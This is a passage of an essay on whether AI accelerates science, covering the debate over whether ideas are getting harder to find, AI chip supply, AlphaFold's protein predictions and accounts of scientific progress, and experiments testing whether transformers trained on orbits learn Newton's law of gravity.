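| Chips, 1971–2014 | A fixed number of transistors | Up about 64,000-fold |
| Medicine, 1975–2006 | A fixed percentage more life expectancy | Down 1.9-fold |
| Medicine, 1975–2006 | Less and less life expectancy as it rises | Up 1.2-fold |

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life instead of using either definition in the table, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that this makes the conclusion almost automatic. If you choose a unit in which progress looks steady, output per year is constant by definition, so productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. This is a good criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere.

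It does much less damage to the claim about exponential growth. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, but add that if even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must be harder still. For computing, at least, percentages are also a sensible unit. A weather forecaster who wants to halve the spacing between the points in a simulated atmosphere needs eight times as many points, and usually time steps half as long, which makes the calculation 16 times bigger. Each further halving takes another factor of 16, or four doublings, so repeatedly adding the same number of transistors would help the forecaster less and less.

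Guzey and colleagues also doubt the figure of 18. Bloom and colleagues themselves calculate that it falls to eight if only semiconductor research is counted, because companies such as Intel also work on other things. Guzey and colleagues then assume that half of the remaining research was for products other than computer chips, which leaves a factor of four. If the best engineers had also moved into software, so that the average researcher had a quarter as many ideas, the increase would disappear. If old companies had also become so bureaucratic that research took twice the effort, ideas would have become easier to find.

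The last three steps are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues offer them only to show how fragile the estimate is. They think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues say that dividing by wages already allows for a loss of talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues answer that pay may not follow ability that closely. Even with a factor of eight, each doubling would have taken about 10% more researchers than the last, so the exact figure affects only how fast effort had to grow.

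A study of one technology also can't show what happens when another replaces it. An economist in the 1930s could have found that vacuum tubes were getting harder to improve without learning anything about transistors. This is close to Deutsch's point about uranium, that nobody knows in advance which field will provide the answer. Bloom and colleagues address this problem by looking at the whole economy. They measure progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. Guzey and colleagues show that this is a poor measure of new knowledge. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

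Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to count ideas more directly by linking patents to census records of American companies from 1977 to 2021. Like Bloom and colleagues, they found that growth in sales per worker stayed flat while research spending tripled. But the number of patents per dollar of research rose overall, falling only among publicly listed companies, which earlier economists had often used as their sample. The number of the most original patents per dollar also rose, including among listed companies.

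They also looked at how a company's patenting changed when it spent more on research. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s with about 4.8% more. These are correlations, and doubling the budget still did not double the patents, but the return on extra research had not fallen. Companies with more new patents also grew faster, and this link was as strong at the end of the period as at the beginning. The growth that patents did not account for had weakened.

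If that is right, falling growth per researcher does not show that discoveries are running out. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. Large numbers of AI systems doing research might then produce plenty of new knowledge but do less for the economy than their builders hope. Patents are also an imperfect measure, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because many ideas are never patented, and those might be the most important ones. Their results cover companies in general and do not show that the next doubling of transistors will take fewer engineers than the last.

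### The supply of AI chips in 2026

The total computing power available for AI grows when chips improve and when factories make more of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies bought Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of the next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. The total stock of computing power for AI tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

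Moore's law cannot account for most of this. Doubling every two years means growing about 1.4-fold a year, so even at its old pace, Moore's law would leave a factor of almost 1.8 to come from better designs and larger orders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an example in which both contributed. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips known as TPUs rose by about 65%, and their combined computing power doubled because more of them were powerful models. Buyers are spending much more to pay for this growth. The AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

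Epoch AI estimates that the amount of work AI agents can do on these chips rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. At that rate, the amount of work would grow 18-fold in less than two years. Chip-makers took 43 years to increase their research effort that much. But only part of the agents' capacity goes into research, and an agent that designed a new transistor would still have to wait months for the test wafers.

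## Predicting protein structures without explaining folding

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in a living cell. Each begins as a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common types, and folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply from DNA, but they used to wait months or years to learn a protein's structure because measuring it is slow. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted most structures about as accurately as experiments measure them. Nobody had given it a theory of folding, and it did not produce one, so it is the best-known candidate counterexample to the explanation claim.

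### What the folding problem asks

In the 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein unfolded with chemicals would refold by itself in a test tube. The sequence and the surrounding liquid must therefore be enough to determine the structure. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find this structure by trying shapes at random. If each link of a 100-link chain can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold within seconds.

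Biochemists want to know which forces determine a protein's final structure, what route the chain takes to reach it so fast, and what structure a given sequence ends in. AlphaFold 2 answers only the last question, which *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) calls "the structure prediction component" of the folding problem. The other two questions matter in practice. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, misfolded proteins clump together in the brain, and knowing the correct structure does not explain why.

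Biophysicists have a general picture of folding, in which the chain moves towards lower energy, partly because its oily parts end up on the inside, away from water. Zakharova (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* by writing that no general principle of folding is known. But nobody can work out the structure of a typical protein from this general picture. Simulating the forces between the atoms takes too much computing for most proteins, and small errors in the forces add up.

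### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 gets most of its information from evolution. Suppose two amino acids are far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation makes the other smaller. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Biologists had used such correlations for years to guess which parts of a protein touch.

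The program first searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences. A neural network then passes information back and forth between two tables, one of the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Jumper and colleagues built some geometry into this stage. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both amino acids to a third. The next stage puts every amino acid at the same point, facing the same way, and then moves and turns each one into place. The network feeds the result back into itself several times. It also scores how accurate each amino acid's predicted position is likely to be.

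The developers trained the network by comparing its predictions with measured structures and adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. They also used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the measured structures.

This work took plenty of explanation. The developers knew why related sequences contain information about structure, and they had reasons to expect a network to do better with triangles. But they did not need to explain why a chain folds as it does. AlphaFold 2 is therefore consistent with the explanation claim if it means only that somebody has to have explanatory ideas about something, but is a serious problem for the stronger claim that new knowledge about proteins has to come from explaining proteins.

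### Fifty years of measurements

The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. To add one, a biologist typically had to purify the protein, grow crystals of it, which fails for many proteins, and work out the atoms' positions from how the crystals scattered X-rays. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. The archive roughly estimates the average cost at $100,000 per structure, so measuring them all again would cost about $17 billion.

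The test also depended on experiments that other people were already doing. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of the CASP contest have collected proteins whose structures researchers have just measured but not yet published. Contestants predict the structures from the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved only slowly until 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach.

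In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. These figures cover 87 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. Jumper and colleagues then tested the network on 3,144 chains that biologists had added to the archive after the network's training data ended, leaving out those that closely resembled a training example. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, so the contest result was not just due to the organizers' choice of proteins.

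DeepMind published predicted structures for nearly all human proteins in 2021. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in these proteins, while AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58%. Some of the other 42% are in stretches of chain that have no fixed structure. The public database now has more than 200 million predictions, over a thousand for every structure in the archive in 2020.

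Demis Hassabis calls this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", a remark Blekhman quotes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. The total is correct if each of 200 million structures would have taken a doctoral student five years. But nobody would have measured most of them, and the figure leaves out the time spent measuring the 170,000 structures the network learned from.

Most of the waiting in the formula for research speed-ups was over when DeepMind started, because an archive of measured protein structures already existed. Einstein was in a similar position with Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured decades before he explained it. This limits what we can conclude from AlphaFold 2 about fields without such an archive, such as research on the long-term effects of drugs. AlphaFold 2 still weakens the pace claim, because once the archive existed, computing replaced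 a slow measurement with a fast prediction for millions of proteins. A project that would have waited a year for a structure can often start the same day.

### Four accounts of scientific progress

Whether AlphaFold 2 counts against Pinker depends on what it means for science to progress. Philosophers have four main answers, which Dellsén compares in *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018).

Karl Popper thought that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. His formula for closeness could not rank one false theory above another, so Ilkka Niiniluoto replaced it with a measure of how similar the world a theory describes is to the real one. *Learning Curves in Orbit* (Stuart and Winters, 2026) gives the example of Earth's population, which is about eight billion. The false claim that it is nine billion is closer to the whole truth than the true claim that it is under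 100 billion, because the false claim is nearly right and much more informative. A predicted structure with every atom slightly out of place is also false but nearly right. Biologists previously had no structure for most of these proteins, so on this account AlphaFold 2 is clearly progress.

Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires a belief to be true and justified. Even if the French physicist René Blondlot's "N-rays" turned out to exist, Bird would deny that Blondlot had made progress, because his observations were so unreliable. Small errors in a predicted protein structure are not a great difficulty for this view, because scientists can still know that the real structure is close to the predicted one. It is harder to say whether a prediction that nobody has checked can be justified.

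Zakharova presents this as three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge, that an unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge, and that scientific knowledge cannot be completely inaccessible to every human. Zakharova rejects the third, drawing on Bird's view that science as a whole can know things that no individual knows. But rejecting the third claim helps only if the network contains a principle of folding, and nobody has found one there.

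The claim that unconfirmed predictions are not knowledge seems easier to give up. Zakharova defends it by pointing out that people who know the odds of a lottery still do not know that their own ticket will lose. But a ticket holder has no evidence about that particular ticket, whereas AlphaFold 2 gives a confidence score for each part of each protein, and its developers have compared those scores with thousands of measurements. A high-confidence prediction is more like a reading from a well-tested thermometer, and people learned temperatures from thermometers long before they had a correct theory of heat. If this comparison is right, the high-confidence predictions count as knowledge, and AlphaFold 2 is progress on Bird's account too.

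For Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, science progresses by solving problems, and a solution does not have to be true as long as it meets the standards of the scientists involved. Bird objects that this makes progress too easy. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. On this view, a theory explaining why could count as a solution, even though the blood does not split diamonds. The objection does not apply to AlphaFold 2, because the contest compared its predictions with real proteins. It is harder to say how many problems AlphaFold 2 solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) asks whether Newton's mechanics solves one problem about Mars or infinitely many, one for each moment of its orbit. Likewise, AlphaFold 2 solved either one problem or 200 million, and it left open the questions about the forces and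 routes of folding.

Stuart and Winters found that working scientists think about AI in much this way. They interviewed 25 people in space research, who talked about whether AI could solve particular problems or extend their abilities, and rarely mentioned truth or understanding. Stuart and Winters use these interviews to develop a new account, in which at least one type of progress consists of improving scientific abilities. However, 20 of the 25 worked for the same organization, and people discussing a tool will naturally say what they use it for.

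Only Finnur Dellsén's account, which ties progress to understanding, causes difficulty, and he has since revised it. *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) proposed that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. AlphaFold 2 qualifies as progress under this definition because prediction is enough, at least if knowing how to run a program counts as grasping how to predict. *Understanding scientific progress* (2021) instead defines understanding something as grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. For a weight on a spring, the acceleration in such a model depends on the stiffness of the spring and the mass of the weight, but not on the weight's volume. Someone who grasps the model can work out what would happen with a stiffer spring.

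A list of finished structures does not provide this for folding. Dellsén distinguishes what constitutes progress from what merely promotes it, and AlphaFold 2 mostly promotes progress on folding, by giving researchers more to work with. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) similarly calls AlphaFold an "oracle" that could help people gain understanding later. But Dellsén measures progress topic by topic, and a predicted structure can add directly to understanding of how a particular protein works. A biologist may learn from it where another molecule can attach to the protein and which mutations would block it.

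The accounts therefore differ on the value of a reliable answer without an explanation. Bird (2022), in *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge*, argues that the history of biology and astronomy is full of modest additions to knowledge that were progress even though they brought no new understanding. Pinker's definition of knowledge is broad enough to include them. So while he can say that understanding of folding did not speed up much, he has to accept that knowledge about proteins did.

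### Have the models learned physics?

In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg uses AlphaFold to argue that progress no longer requires simple theories. But besides being simple, a good theory often works in cases quite unlike the ones that suggested it. Researchers can therefore look for something like a theory inside a network by testing it on cases quite unlike its training data.

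There are reasons to expect they would find one. Philosophers have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Rowbottom and colleagues think that if this argument works at all, it works for AlphaFold 2 (*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, 2024). *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that AlphaFold 2's predictions include structural elements that do not occur in the measured structures. It concludes that the system itself understands proteins to some extent in Dellsén's sense, and treats human understanding as a separate question. It also raises the possibility that folding has no simpler description.

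Systems newer than AlphaFold 2 have gained capability while their builders put in less biology by hand. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 did, and its designers removed several chemical rules they had built into the older system. ESMFold, from another group, does not line up related sequences at all. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it uses a network trained on sequences much as a language model is trained on text, and researchers have used it to predict more than 600 million structures.

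On a standard set of small molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% within two ångströms of the measured position, against 38% for the previous best system of its kind. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models would change when binding became impossible. They began with CDK2, a human protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold it. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, generated a new prediction with each model, and ran physical simulations of the altered proteins for comparison.

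| Change to the 11 amino acids | Time ATP stayed bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| Replaced with glycine, the smallest | 42% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | ATP entirely in the pocket in two models, and shifted but still drawn to it in the others |
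| Replaced with amino acids of very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP in the pocket, in much the same position |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than Masters and colleagues suggest, because ATP stayed in place for a good part of their own simulation. The failures in the other two tests are hard to excuse, because the new amino acids fill the pocket and some of the predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, but three of the four models also failed on a protein that was not. When the researchers made the same changes to 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 left the small molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

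Changing the small molecule gave more mixed results. The researchers attached methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens, to a glucose molecule. Each addition should have made it harder for the glucose to bind, and AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first addition. Masters and colleagues call this the expected response, but in their simulation the glucose with one methyl group still stayed bound 81% of the time. When they replaced ATP's negative charge with a positive one, AlphaFold 3 eventually moved part of the molecule away from the pocket, so it seems to have learned something about electric charge.

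Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, and a simulation is only an approximation, but the researchers give a convincing reason for the failures. Changing 11 amino acids out of about 300 hardly affects the search for related proteins, so a model receives almost the same evidence and gives almost the same answer. It has learned what usually goes with a protein of that family. This works well for predicting the structures of natural proteins, which evolution has already tested, but poorly for finding out what would happen if a protein were different. Understanding in Dellsén's later sense would answer questions of that sort. A network that other researchers trained on orbits has a similar weakness.

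Models may also score well on standard tests partly because they have memorized training data. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, a study from August 2026, notes the concern that these tests resemble the training data too closely. Yet a model can be useful without having learned much physics. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to a given protein, in which researchers using AlphaFold 2's predictions did about as well as those using measured structures.

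### Learning from a model nobody can read

Engineers can print out every number in a neural network and still be unable to say how it reaches its answers. Philosophers call such a model opaque. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model.

Sullivan starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board soon separates into blocks, although no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own type. The model shows how a city could become segregated, and the details of its code do not matter. To show that real cities became segregated this way, we need evidence about why people move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

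Sullivan then compares three networks that are equally opaque. One recognizes skin cancer in photographs, and doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, and seems to rely partly on which tests doctors ordered. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-profile photographs. Its makers took it as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but it partly tracked grooming and how people pose. Sullivan concludes that we can learn most from the first and least from the third, because they differ in how much outside evidence connects what they detect to what they predict.

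AlphaFold 2 is a difficult case for this view. The evidence linking its predictions to real proteins is about as strong as such evidence gets, yet we have learned little from it about why proteins fold. Sullivan could reply that this evidence concerns only the final structures, and that nobody has linked the steps inside the network to the steps of folding. That is a fair reply, but making that link would first require finding out what the network's steps are, and its opacity makes that difficult. Her argument works better for the skin cancer network, where doctors already had most of the explanation.

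In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions the comparison with models like Schelling's and compares these networks instead to phenomenological models, such as tide tables, which describe a pattern but not what produces it. This comparison suits AlphaFold 2 better, because more evidence makes a tide table more trustworthy without turning it into an explanation. Sullivan herself gives opacity a larger role in her later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), where she argues that when mistakes would do more harm, we need both better evidence and a more transparent model.

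Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues instead that a scientist can get an idea from anywhere, including a dream, as long as there is some other way to justify it. His best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic one called its signature, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably a connection. They checked which inputs affected the prediction most, which narrowed the search to three quantities. Their first conjecture failed on some specially constructed knots, but they corrected it and proved the result. The proof does not mention the network, so the network's opacity does not affect whether the theorem is true.

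Duede's other example is much less convincing. A network learned to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake, scoring 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. Researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained most of the forecasts, which Duede describes as a new insight into earthquakes. But Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network for aftershock pattern forecasting*, had already matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. They scored 0.86 using only the distance from the main earthquake and how far the fault had slipped. The network may have drawn attention to a weak theory, but researchers did not need it to improve on that theory.

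This does not undermine Duede's general point, which the knot theorem supports well enough. But that point does not cover AlphaFold 2, as Duede acknowledges in a footnote that gives protein folding as a case where scientists treat the output itself as the finding. According to Zakharova, most scientists use a predicted structure from the database without measuring the structure themselves. Those looking for drugs get an indirect check later, when they test in the laboratory whether a molecule binds to the protein. If it does not bind, however, the predicted structure is only one of several things that could be wrong.

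### Producing more and understanding less

Even if opaque models can help a careful scientist, they might still be bad for science as a whole. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". Researchers who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They may also come to favour questions that AI is good at answering, and not notice that they have stopped asking others.

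The reception of AlphaFold 2 gives them some support. Many people announced that it had solved the protein folding problem, although the Nobel committee's 2024 citation more carefully credited Hassabis and John Jumper with solving structure prediction. There is also some evidence of narrowing. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by James Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and win promotion sooner, but that their papers tend to concentrate on a smaller set of popular questions. These are correlations, and AI may have spread first in fields that were already crowded.

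Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* offers a reply to Messeri and Crockett: scientists can gain a practical kind of understanding by working with an AI system as a tool or a collaborator. A chemist who has learned when to distrust AlphaFold's predictions understands something useful, even if it is not why proteins fold. This is a better reply than saying that scientists have always relied on things they do not understand. A biologist who uses a measured structure may know little about how X-rays scatter, but somebody else does and can say when the method will fail, whereas nobody could have said in advance which altered pockets AlphaFold 3 would get wrong.

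Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could reduce scientific progress. They write that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially but progress has not kept up, which they call the production-progress paradox. If writing papers is not what holds science back, an AI system that writes them faster will not help much. It could do harm if it also spreads errors or produces so many papers that reviewers and readers miss good ideas.

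The first half of this argument uses the same arithmetic as Pinker's pace claim, with human attention rather than experiments as the slow part. The second half needs more evidence. Estimates of how far progress has slowed depend heavily on the measure used, as the dispute over Bloom and colleagues showed, and a rise in papers per discovery does not prove that the extra papers delay discoveries. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a post that summarizes the essay, called its introduction and framing misleading. The essay does open with forecasts that AI will cure cancer and double the human lifespan, but its argument is mainly about human scientists using AI tools within today's system of journals and careers. AI that did the research itself, or checked other people's, might relieve the shortage of attention.

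The danger that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is also much smaller when someone independent scores the results. In the protein contest, AlphaFold 2 competed with 145 other entries, and the assessors needed only the measured structures to judge which was best.

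## Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

Planetary orbits make a cleaner test than AlphaFold, because physicists know the law that produces orbits, while biologists have no short law of protein folding to look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on orbits until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they tested whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, they found no sign that it had.

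### Kepler's rules and Newton's law

Between 1609 and 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published three rules about the planets, based mainly on decades of measurements by Tycho Brahe. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. With these rules an astronomer could predict where Mars would be in ten years. Kepler also looked for a cause and thought that a force from the sun pushed the planets around, but he never found the correct explanation.

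Isaac Newton published it in 1687. Any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Kepler's rules follow from this and Newton's laws of motion. For example, a planet that takes a time T to go around a circle of radius r has an acceleration of 4π²r/T² towards the centre. The pull of a sun of mass M has to supply it, so GM/r² = 4π²r/T², and therefore

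T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

This is Kepler's third rule, but it now shows that the constant depends on the mass at the centre. Astronomers could therefore use the orbits of Jupiter's moons to work out how heavy Jupiter is compared with the sun.

Newton's law also applies to more than the orbits of planets. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple is, so the Earth's pull on it should be 3,600 times weaker. An apple falls 4.9 metres in its first second, so the moon should fall about 1.4 millimetres below a straight line in one second, and it does. The law explains why most coasts have two high tides a day, since the moon pulls hardest on the near side of the Earth and least on the far side. In 1705 Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return in 1758, which it did.

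Deutsch calls this reach, meaning that an explanation can solve problems nobody had in mind when they came up with it. In his view, reach comes from what the explanation claims, not from scientists guessing afterwards that a pattern will continue. If all masses attract each other, the oceans cannot be an exception. Kepler's rules had some reach too, since they work for Jupiter's moons and for planets discovered later, but these are all small bodies orbiting a large one. Reach does not guarantee truth. Astronomers used Newton's law to find Neptune in 1846, and later to predict a planet inside Mercury's orbit that does not exist.

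Reach also matters for the claim about pace, because an explanation that covers many fields is more likely to have a quick test in one of them. Halley's prediction took 53 years to test, but Newton could check the moon's motion against numbers he already had.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and gave it orbits in a form much like text. They simulated stars with between half and five times the sun's mass, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The dataset contained ten million solar systems and 20 billion tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

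The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was still about a thousand times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little more on a new task) to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system. They supplied the right answer for 1% of the points. This should have been enough if the network had been using something like Newton's law to predict positions, but its force predictions were poor. A simple method that looked up the two most similar examples did well when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities.

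In a larger version they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using 10,000 solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that tries out formulas and keeps those that are both short and accurate. From the simple method's predictions, it recovered Newton's law every time. From the transformer's predictions, it produced a different formula for each of five samples:

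| Sample of solar systems | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of the five laws, the force does not depend on distance. The five laws are good evidence that the network was not applying one law everywhere. They do not show that the network contains these laws, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

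### How the probe works

Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 will probably guess that 8 comes next, although infinitely many rules fit. A learning method's inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make when the data leave the answer open. Vafa and colleagues use a general test they call an inductive bias probe. They give a network small new tasks and examine what it guesses when the data don't settle the answer.

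In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends entirely on its current state, meaning the masses, positions and velocities. Two nearly identical states should therefore get nearly the same answer in any task where the answer depends smoothly on the state. The researchers invented 100 such tasks with 100 examples each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

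Researchers can run this test without examining the network's inner workings, but they must first specify a theory to test for. They can find out that a network does not extrapolate as Newton's theory would, but not what it does instead.

The researchers found a clue in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but their boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. This makes sense, because training to predict moves doesn't require a network to distinguish between boards that have the same legal moves.

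The main probe in the orbit experiment is probably too harsh, because both the force and the state it tests depend on a planet's mass, which no network could have worked out from the sequences. A planet's path does not depend on its own mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor, and Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets. This does not explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, where the forces were rescaled so that the masses did not matter. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be worked out from their motion, and the formula search still returned an incorrect law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

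The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, all trained on plenty of physics. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and ten values of the force, with nothing to indicate that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Changing how the transformer learns

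Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates back out of the trained network, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot measure distances well enough to use a law that depends on them.

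They therefore gave their own transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors fed into later predictions until the planet flew into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the transformer much better at recovering from its own errors.

The model now predicted well, but it still worked more like Kepler than like Newton. When it could use the last 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force only roughly, with an R² of about 0.9. When they limited it to the last two positions, R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

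The reason is easy to see if we write out how a planet moves over a short time Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network only has to learn the acceleration, which comes from gravity. If it is given 100 positions, it can avoid calculating the acceleration by fitting an ellipse to them and following the curve.

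Liu and colleagues present these changes as minimal assumptions, but they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs no more. They also gave every sun the same mass. In the earlier experiment the stars' masses varied tenfold, and the same fix would need at least one more position there, because two are not enough to tell how strongly a particular star pulls. The network does not write down a law, as they point out, and they found the force because they knew to look for it.

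The version that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. A developer who kept the network with the best predictions would have discarded the one closer to Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues expect the force version to work better in situations unlike its training data, where reach would matter most, but this is speculation.

### Getting a formula out

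Three years before the transformer experiment, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) recovered Newton's law of gravity as a written formula. It used 30 years of positions, at half-hour intervals, for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. A NASA service calculated these positions using a model of gravity fitted to measurements, so they were cleaner than raw observations.

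The network had one adjustable number for each body and computed an interaction for each of the 465 pairs. The researchers made the interactions on the two bodies in each pair equal and opposite, following Newton's third law. They then added up the interactions on each body and divided the sum by that body's adjustable number to get its acceleration, following Newton's second law. The interaction therefore had to serve as a force and the number as a mass. They also rotated the data at random to keep the network from learning a preferred direction in space.

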